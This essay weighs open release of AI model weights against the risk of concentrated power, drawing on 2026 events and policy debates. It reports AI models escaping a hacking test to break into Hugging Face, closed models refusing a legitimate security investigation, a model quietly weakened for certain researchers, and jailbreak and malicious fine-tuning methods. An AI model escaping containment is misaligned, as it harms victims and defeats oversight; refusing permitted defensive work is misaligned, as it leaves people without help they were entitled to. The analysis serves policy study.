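# Open release of AI models and the risk of concentrated power: when limits are justified

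## What open release and power concentration mean

Open release means publishing the weights of a trained AI model for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Power concentration means that a few people or organisations can impose their will on everyone else because they control advanced AI. Publishing the weights of a capable model spreads abilities that a handful of companies and governments would otherwise hold, but it also removes most ways to monitor, restrict or withdraw the model. Whether to limit such a release depends on which effect matters more in the circumstances.

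### Weights and degrees of openness

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The final settings hold most of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. Its files take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

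The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells or grants access through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send the model requests. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from most closed to most open. At the four closed levels, outsiders cannot use the model at all, can use it through a single app, can use it through an API, or can also fine-tune it through the API, meaning train it further on their own examples. At the three open levels, outsiders can download the weights alone, the weights with training data and code under a restrictive licence, or all of these without restrictions.

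Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the developer of an open-source model must release the weights, the training software and all the training data it can legally share, so that others can study and rebuild the system as well as use it. People often use "open source" more loosely, for any model they can download. The Swiss model Apertus comes with nearly everything the definition requires, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents public training datasets, along with weights and code under a permissive licence. Most developers release less. *What Carries Forward* (2026), an audit of 41 selected model releases, classes 27 as open-weight and 14 as open-source or reproducible.

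The weights matter most for questions of power and safety. Training data and code let outsiders check how a developer made a model, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose it.

### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

A customer uses a closed model on the provider's terms. The provider can monitor requests, limit their number, check who is asking, block a user at any time, and replace the underlying model without notice (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). Governments can also control customers' access through the provider. In the summer of 2026, the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, over security concerns (Chen, 2026, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*), and no customer had a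 copy to keep using.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep that version permanently, run it without sending data to anyone, fine-tune it without restriction and share copies. They can also alter its safeguards, chiefly the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove these safeguards. This takes some skill, but people without that skill can then download the modified version. Customers have also used fine-tuning services to override safeguards on closed models, but in those cases the provider can close the customer's account.

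Hardware considerably limits what people can do with a large model they download. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $200,000 in total, even at reduced numerical precision. Kimi K3 is much larger. Its weights alone would nearly fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, and running the model takes more memory still. Most people who use an open-weight model of that size will rent the machines or go through a company that hosts it.

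Licences only partly limit who uses an openly released model. Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. A large cloud business has lawyers and assets, so it will probably comply. Other users may not. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

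### No recall and no central monitoring

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart. Three of them (broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally) make open models useful. The dispute over limits is mainly about the other two, which are that the developer cannot take back a released model and cannot see or moderate how people use it. Both camps accept these as facts. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, acknowledges them, and so does Anthropic, which disputes much of the letter's optimism about safety.

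An open release can be only partly reversed. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but deletion doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as the provider of a closed model can. They can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

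A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI opened GLM-5.3 in stages: vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through an API followed, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations. The early stage is an example of structured access, in which chosen outsiders use or study a model under conditions while the developer keeps the weights. The irreversibility of release is often a good reason to wait, but a later release might come too late to matter if the holders of a closed model can use the delay to entrench themselves.

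A developer that releases a model openly can no longer monitor its use centrally. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where an open model can run: the user's own machines, general cloud services, and platforms that specialise in hosting models. By default, the developer cannot see how the model is used in any of them. The specialised platforms know which models they serve, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but a determined misuser can run the model elsewhere. Researchers are working on watermarks and fingerprints that would trace a modified model or its output back to the source, but Tse and colleagues judge both harder to sustain once the weights are public.

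These properties also make open release attractive as a check on power. A developer that cannot recall a model cannot cut off a rival, a critic or a foreign country, and one that cannot monitor how the model is used cannot spy on users. Safeguards that restore the developer's control over the model would restore its power over users to the same extent.

### Development, provision and control

People who disagree about concentration in AI sometimes mean different things by the word. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three kinds. Development is concentrated when a few organisations build most of the leading models. Provision is concentrated when a few companies run the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated when a few people decide what AI systems do, including which tasks they perform, on what inputs, and how they are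 fine-tuned. Control could range from a single head of government directing every major system to billions of people each directing their own.

Kimi K3 shows that a model's developer need not be its only provider. Krywko reports that the company that built it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model too. Microsoft's cloud catalogue, for example, offers a version hosted by another firm, Fireworks AI (*FW Kimi K3*). With a popular closed chatbot, a single company both develops and provides the model, but millions of users decide from hour to hour what it works on.

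A commenter on the post objected that the three form a chain, in which whoever holds the models and the machines can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected them to do so during a rapid advance in AI, which would make dispersed control an illusion. The post's author replied with the example of Amazon's rented servers. Amazon has final control over its machines, but it depends on customers' fees and in practice lets them run what they like. The author argued that contracts and law could protect AI users as they protect bank account holders. However, the author conceded that if a government could simply nationalise the companies, it might turn out to have had control all along.

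The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos at least partly supports the objection. Customers directed those models day to day until a government stepped in. Customers who rent access to a model do have control over it, but only for as long as the provider and the state that governs it allow. Downloading the weights ends the dependence on the developer, though users still depend on hardware. Nor does it by itself spread development, since a company that downloads Kimi K3 can adapt it but still lacks the means to train a successor from scratch. Open release therefore acts most directly on provision and control. Power concentration, as defined above, is ultimately about control, and concentrated development or provision is dangerous mainly because it can lead to concentrated control.

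### Pace, number and lead

How much a release spreads power, and how much harm it risks, depends heavily on three variables.

The frontier is the level of the most capable existing models, and the pace of progress is how fast that level rises. This pace can be measured in points per year on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score.

The number of controlling organisations means how many organisations can independently decide what frontier models do. A company that rents a frontier model does not count, because its supplier can refuse to serve it. Five developers that all answer to one government may count as one. Richard Ngo, a researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, has proposed thinking about the arrival of advanced AI on roughly this scale, from one organisation in one country to many organisations in many countries.

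The capability lead is the distance between the leading developer and the next one, measured in months or in points. A lead that stays the same in months grows in points when progress speeds up. Suppose the runner-up reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. If the frontier rises by 12 points a year, the leader is 6 points ahead. If it rises by 48 points a year, the leader is 24 points ahead, which could give it an ability nobody else has rather than just a slightly better product.

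The capability lead differs from the open-weight lag, which is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. If two closed developers were level and every open model was a year behind them, the lead would be zero and the lag twelve months. Estimates of the lag vary with the task and the date. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 range of 5 to 22 months, and Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year in early 2026. Chen reported in July 2026 that new Chinese releases had made Western analysts less confident that China's models were at least six months behind.

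### Concentration as a cost of limits and as a reason for them

The more familiar argument is that limiting open release concentrates power. If the law or the developer's own policy keeps weights private, the capability stays with those who already have it. This adds to concentration risk, which is the chance of extreme power concentration multiplied by the harm it would do. That risk has to be weighed against the expected harm that release adds through misuse and through loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. The loss-of-control part is contested. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, though one of the two organisations behind their framework publishes open-weight models itself.

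In rough form, a limit is worth having when

safety costs avoided > concentration risk added + other benefits lost

where the other benefits include research, competition and privacy. Nobody can fill in these quantities with much precision. The inequality is still useful, because it shows that a large safety cost does not settle the matter alone, and neither does a large concentration risk.

Open release can also increase the concentration of power, which is then a reason for limits. Everyone can download an open release, including an actor who is already dominant or dangerous. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors. If such an actor gains more from a release than its rivals and victims do, the release widens its advantage. The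 alleged military use of Meta's models would be an example, if the allegations are true and the models made a real difference. The argument does not apply to every powerful adversary. Anthropic worries most about authoritarian governments that build superior models of their own, and it considers open weights irrelevant to that worry.

### Marginal risk

A decision about one release affects only its marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the increase in risk over what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. If an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards is already on Hugging Face, publishing another adds little risk, however dangerous such models may be in total. If the only equally capable model is closed and has working safeguards, the release adds whatever harm those safeguards were preventing. In early 2024, they reviewed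 seven kinds of misuse and found that existing studies mostly failed to measure marginal risk. Models have become far more capable since then, so the review is more useful for deciding how to measure marginal risk than for estimating its current size.

The same comparison applies to concentration. Withholding a model leaves power more concentrated only to the extent that the model would have given people something they couldn't already get. Limiting a model that is well behind the best one available for download therefore has little effect on safety or on who holds power. The hard decisions concern models at least as capable as the best open ones, where both the risks to safety and the effect on power can be large.

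Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in using marginal risk, which is that small increases add up. Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little compared with what was already public. After twenty such releases, the yearly chance is two percentage points higher, but no developer had to account for the total increase because each release became part of the baseline for the next.

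## The case for open release as a check on concentrated power

People who defend open release as a check on power argue that when only a few organisations can supply an ability that everyone else relies on, they can set conditions on its use that most users will have to accept. A published model gives those users an alternative. The argument applies even if AI companies mean well and misuse is a serious danger, because it is about people having to trust a supplier they cannot leave.

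### How dependence becomes leverage

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski compares AI to railways, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who gained power. A ministry that has rebuilt its work around a rented model depends on its supplier roughly as a factory depends on its only electricity company. The supplier can raise the price, refuse certain tasks, hand records to a government or close the account. Even if it does none of these, it has influence, because a customer who could lose access tomorrow will be careful not to offend it.

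*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing research on language models, without telling them. After complaints, Anthropic began disclosing the restriction but kept it in place. The company cited safety, which Ng found unconvincing. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it. Customers can hardly detect such a change in a hosted model, but someone who runs a downloaded copy knows that the file has not changed.

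A downloaded copy also comes with no contract that a supplier could end. Krikorian (2026) makes this point in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, arguing that the power to revoke access comes from the service agreement rather than the model, so a company can use it only against its own customers. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the industry letter defending open models.

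The result is a floor under everyone's capability. Suppose a firm gains $10 million a year from the best closed model and would gain $8 million from the best model it can download. Without the open model, a threat to cut the firm off is a threat to take away $10 million. With it, the firm stands to lose only $2 million, and it can refuse any demand that would cost more than that. In rough form,

supplier's leverage = value of the supplier's model − value of the best alternative

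and an open release raises the last term for everyone at once, including firms that never download anything. Rival closed models raise it too. Open weights add most when the closed suppliers act together, when one government can direct them all, or when they all refuse the same task. Many users seem to have a workable alternative already: Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work while earning about 4% of the money.

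Models that anyone can download protect people much better from losing access to a model than from having one used against them. A government or company with a far stronger model doesn't need to threaten to cut off its customers, because it can use the model against people directly. Downloadable models also fall further behind the most advanced ones unless someone keeps releasing new ones. A 2024 Chatham House essay, which made an earlier version of this argument, described how readily developers stop. OpenAI, which began with openness as part of its identity, wrote in 2023 that its original thinking about openness had been wrong. The French company Mistral kept a leading model private less than a year after launching as an open-source lab.

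### The June 2026 restriction

That summer, the US government showed how quickly access to a model can end. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

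The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Weaker models that Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded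 early access to future models.

Other countries and companies drew the lesson that advocates of open release would want them to. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the British government began to assess what the country would lose without access to American frontier models. Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* reports that developers who had built products on Fable 5 said they felt burned, and that interest in open models grew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, the Chinese developer Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that American models were unreliable.

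The episode shows that a government can take a model away from users worldwide within hours and without a public explanation. It is weaker evidence of how much open weights would have helped. Users were without Fable 5 for less than three weeks and could switch to another closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over their next best option. Open weights would have mattered far more if the order had covered every American developer.

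Supporters of limits can cite the same events as a reason to keep models closed, since a state can stop a dangerous model only if somebody can switch it off. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order lacked a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

### Activists under authoritarian rule

Losing a model or having a company read their requests is a commercial problem for most businesses, but it can mean prison for a dissident. Gladstein (2026), in the Journal of Democracy essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, draws on two years of work with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. He argues that hosted services are unsafe for activists because the company can read what they type, governments can request it, and spies or rogue employees can steal it. Paying for these services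 also usually requires a card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people.

Gladstein says activists have used AI agents to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He thinks people who face a government equipped with AI need AI of their own to resist it.

He concedes that the private version of this is at an early stage. Models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents that activists need, so a dissident must find a powerful computer or rent one. If she rents, the hosting company could receive the same government request that OpenAI or Anthropic would. Open weights still help because she can choose among hosts in several countries, but she again has to trust a company.

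The police can also download an open model, and how much they gain depends on what they already have. China has strong AI developers of its own, so another open model may add little to its surveillance while helping dissidents a good deal. A poorer autocracy with no AI industry might gain more from a release than its opponents do, particularly if it can afford the hardware and they cannot. Gladstein's examples make a good case that activists benefit from AI they control, but they don't show whether activists or the government would gain more in a given country.

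### The July 2026 letter

The case for open release gained most of its corporate backing in late July, when the US government was considering action against Chinese open models. The White House had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through distillation, by training it on the outputs of another model, Fable. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

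Much of the text concerns economics. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and protect customers from being locked into one provider. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

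They argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. Attackers can breach closed models, and closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The June shutdown is a good example of a single point of failure, since one order to one company stopped a service everywhere. But if thousands of organisations build on the same open weights, they all inherit any hidden flaw, and no central provider can fix it for them.

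The signatories also argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and study the attacks. They expect many outside researchers to find and fix more weaknesses than a closed company's staff would. They compare this to open-source software, but the comparison is imperfect because programmers can read source code line by line, while researchers with a model's weights still have to infer most of its behaviour from tests. Anthropic, which did not sign, says it has never sought a ban on open models but doubts that broad access favours defenders, especially in biology.

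The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product its maker can withdraw, but it is harder to defend for open models, which nobody can recall, because the harm that justifies a protection may come from copies people already have. This may soon be a practical problem, since Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

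### The Hugging Face incident

A week before the letter, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, described an attack on its systems. Supporters of open release soon began citing it as their best example of a defender who needed open weights. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

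Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems.

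On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models. According to The Indian Express's summary of the disclosure, some of the company's most advanced models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face.

GLM-5.2 made Hugging Face's investigation much faster, but the company's own monitoring, which also relied on AI, had already flagged the intrusion. The company ended the intrusion by closing the vulnerable code paths, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Some retellings overstate the open model's role. The investor Gavin Baker, for example, wrote in August that an open-source model had been the only solution. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own hardware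 before an attack.

Similar refusals have occurred elsewhere. SC Media quotes Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who still uses the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code. That works only as long as Anthropic keeps Opus 4.6 in service. Another remedy would be looser safeguards for vetted defenders, such as the security partners who received Mythos 5, but a company would need approval before an attack.

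The incident therefore supports the claim that defenders need the best model that will do the job, and that an open model can meet that need even when closed ones are more capable. Because the intruder came from a closed developer, it also supports the signatories' warning that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. It does not establish whether defenders gain on balance. That would require comparing the investigations that open models speed up with the attacks they make possible, across many incidents. The same events suggest how much damage attackers could do if models as capable as OpenAI's were available to download.

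### Concentrate or distribute

Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, made the starkest version of this argument in August 2026. On the podcast All-In, he had repeated a claim that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said his company might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic flatly denied it. Baker thanked the Anthropic researcher who had corrected him, then turned to a more general argument. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) reproduced that argument in Chinese.

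Baker reasoned that anyone who believes AI is dangerous can either use regulation to concentrate it in the hands of selected companies and politicians, or distribute it widely. He granted that there are serious arguments for both options and chose distribution. As historical support, he cited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had written that trusting an enlightened absolute power to provide for humanity "hasn't led to safe or positive outcomes" (quoted in Reece 2026). Baker also wants as many AIs as possible to exist, so that at least one is likely to share his values and so that they keep each other in check.

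Having many independent AIs raises the chance that at least one shares Baker's values, but it also raises the chance that at least one is set on mass murder. If each of 100 AIs has a 1% chance of the first and a 1% chance of the second, the chance of at least one such AI is about 63% in each case. Spreading AI widely is safer only if the well-behaved systems can stop the dangerous one in time. They may be able to do so with fraud or propaganda, where a victim can recover and respond, but this is much less certain with a pandemic.

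Amodei replied that Baker had offered a false choice. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than a mob does. He added that California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Kahn makes a similar point about competition, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. These replies show that regulation need not concentrate power. But they depend on institutions that are independent of both the companies and the government of the day, and by Anthropic's own account, the June order did not come from such an independent process.

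Konwinski also rejects the choice between openness at all costs and control by a few labs. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he worries about what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only by joining a handful of secretive companies. He thinks safety comes from correcting errors, and that people find more errors when more of them can look. He cites the internet as a precedent, which could have become a closed system run by telecoms and computing companies if its designers had not kept the basic protocols open.

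He does not think openness alone will be enough, since training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and he proposes a research commons with its own computing power and staff. His examples of error correction are medicine and aviation, where people learn from openly reported mistakes. But regulators in both fields also test drugs and certify aircraft before the public can use them, so the examples are better evidence for outside scrutiny than for unrestricted release.

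### Motives on both sides

In late 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, a US senator called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He said the company was using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

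LeCun's suspicion of the threat looks weaker now, because an AI system broke into Hugging Face on its own some months later. His worry about the rules could still be right, since testing requirements can burden small developers whatever the motive behind them. He also does not always side against Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that when the US government restricted Fable and Mythos, he compared the decision to banning the printing press.

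Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Closed developers benefit when regulators scrutinise their open rivals, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is committed to open source and has raised €1 billion. The letter's signatories include Baker's own firm, the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and firms such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, which host open models for paying customers. Nvidia sells more chips as more people run their own models, and it has committed $26 billion to building open ones, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026). Gladstein reports that it has also acquired Hugging Face. The signatories' arguments may still be right, but their number is poor evidence that open release is safe.

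How they treat their own best models is more informative. The letter contains no promise to publish anything. Google gives away its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed, as Hyperdensity notes. Meta paused its open releases, and Zuckerberg announced in August that they would resume. Shortly before the letter appeared, Meta also launched Muse Spark and kept it closed, citing security. The company evidently accepts that some models are too risky to publish, at least when it can make that decision itself.

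## The case for limiting release of the most capable models

The case for limits concerns models that could help someone kill large numbers of people or disable computer systems that a country depends on. Supporters of limits argue that publishing such a model helps every attacker at once and permanently, while defences may take years to build. Much of the dispute is about which models are that dangerous and who should decide.

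### One release and every later attacker

A company that sells access to a closed model can block attackers one by one, though it will miss some. Once the weights are public, nobody can block any of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people a year try to cause a mass-casualty attack. Without AI, each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1%. Suppose also that a capable model raises the chance to one in 10,000 for anyone it helps. The yearly chance of at least one successful attack then rises to about 0.6% if the model is closed and its safeguards keep 95% of these people from getting help, and to about 9.5% if everyone can download it.

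Over ten years, the chance of at least one success is about 6% with the closed model and 63% with the open one. The closed developer can also respond to a near miss by tightening its safeguards or withdrawing the model, whereas after an open release the danger falls only as defences improve.

The gap shrinks if the model adds little to what attackers can already do, or if they can easily get around a closed model's safeguards. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are inputs that defeat safeguards across many requests. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten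 times would still have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But OpenAI can see those attempts and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, whereas someone running a downloaded model can keep trying without anyone noticing.

The calculation also depends on closed weights staying secret. Critics of limits point out that spies or insiders might steal them, in which case secrecy mainly deprives honest users. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further in early October 2026, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He revisits that judgement in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

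An accidental leak onto the public internet would have the same effect as an open release. A spy agency that stole the weights, however, would have good reason to keep them to itself, so most would-be attackers still wouldn't have them. Weak security therefore makes a limit less effective against misuse but doesn't make it useless. If a developer has a 10% chance of a leak within a year, it still has a 90% chance of keeping the model from the public for that year. For concentration of power, secret theft is worse than open release, because the thief and the developer would share an ability that nobody else has. A government that limits open release therefore has a strong reason to also demand good security from closed developers.

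### Amodei's statement of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter, Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he did not consider such bans useful. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main concern is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's, which they could use to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable of these threats. In his view, the danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

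His secondary concerns are misuse and the risk that powerful models have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks these risks may be higher for open models from any country, because their developers have so little control over them after release. But he does not think banning American businesses from using them would help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

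Amodei asks governments to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testers would check each model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that fully exempt less capable models, such as those built by startups and universities. He writes that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks China may agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too.

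Amodei rejects a ban on open models as a category, but his position would in effect limit particular releases based on test results. Mandatory testing achieves little unless someone can block a model that fails, and Anthropic has said that governments should have that power. If an open model failed because users could strip out its safeguards, its developer would presumably have to keep it closed or make it less dangerous.

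His ranking also shows where he and the defenders of open release disagree about power. He most fears concentrated power in the hands of a foreign state. His remedy is to keep America ahead, and only a few American companies are at the frontier. A reader who distrusts those companies, or the government that can give them orders, will see his remedy as another way of concentrating power.

### The charge of regulatory capture

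Critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its business. Amodei agrees that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says he has never wanted one. His proposal is better evidence than his account of his motives. The tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic's own models, and most small developers would be exempt.

A mandatory safety test that applies equally to open and closed models can still be much harder for open ones to pass. A closed developer whose model gives dangerous answers can add a filter to its service and pass. An open developer has to show that the model is still safe after an attacker has modified it. If nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, mandatory testing would leave the frontier to closed companies. That outcome may be justified when the danger is real, because open models are harder to make safe. But it is crucial that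 the testers are independent, since a company that could influence the tests could use them to exclude its rivals.

The exemption also depends on a model's capability rather than its developer's wealth, so a small laboratory that fine-tuned a powerful open model could face the same tests as Google.

Some opponents of regulation reject any rule that could stop an open release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both satisfy them and deal with catastrophic risk. If anyone may post any model whatever the government decides, the law cannot stop the release that causes the catastrophe. He notes that they object even to bills that in practice leave open models unrestricted and impose expensive requirements on closed developers. His logic is sound for releases, but a government could still reduce the harm in other ways, such as by paying for better defences. The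 argument is therefore strongest for dangers that defences cannot contain in time.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

As an example of such a danger, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models may be able to turn viruses into pandemic-level weapons quickly and with widely available materials. He writes that defending against these weapons is an operational task that would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

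The attacker's advantage comes from timing. The attacker has to succeed only once, and a contagious virus then spreads without further effort. An outbreak that began with 100 infections and doubled every week would reach about 100 million in 20 weeks if nothing slowed it. Meanwhile, defenders have to identify the virus, design a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it to whole populations. A better AI model might shorten the design stage to days, but it would do much less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution.

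Giving everyone the same model doesn't benefit attackers and defenders equally. Governments could narrow the gap by stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection, but these measures take years. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes send a fix to most of its users within days.

The size of the attacker's advantage is uncertain. Amodei says that models "may" gain this ability and that the question should be settled by testing. Making a pathogen also takes practical laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and a model can supply only some of that skill. Supporters of limits respond that waiting for proof is unusually dangerous here, because the proof could be a pandemic caused by a model that nobody can withdraw.

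### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models in years. Before releasing them, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and rewarded the model for doing well at them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

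The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area. The testers also examined whether the release would add to what people could already download, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them.

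These results are from an earlier generation of models, but the test design is still good. OpenAI measured what the model could do after the kind of changes a well-equipped attacker could make. Testing the model as shipped would have measured mostly its refusals, which an attacker can remove.

Each question also makes up for a weakness in the other. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, so it misses the build-up of small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about in the *International AI Safety Report*. The "High" level avoids this problem because it stays fixed when other developers publish stronger models. But holding back a model above that level achieves little once somebody else has published an equally capable one.

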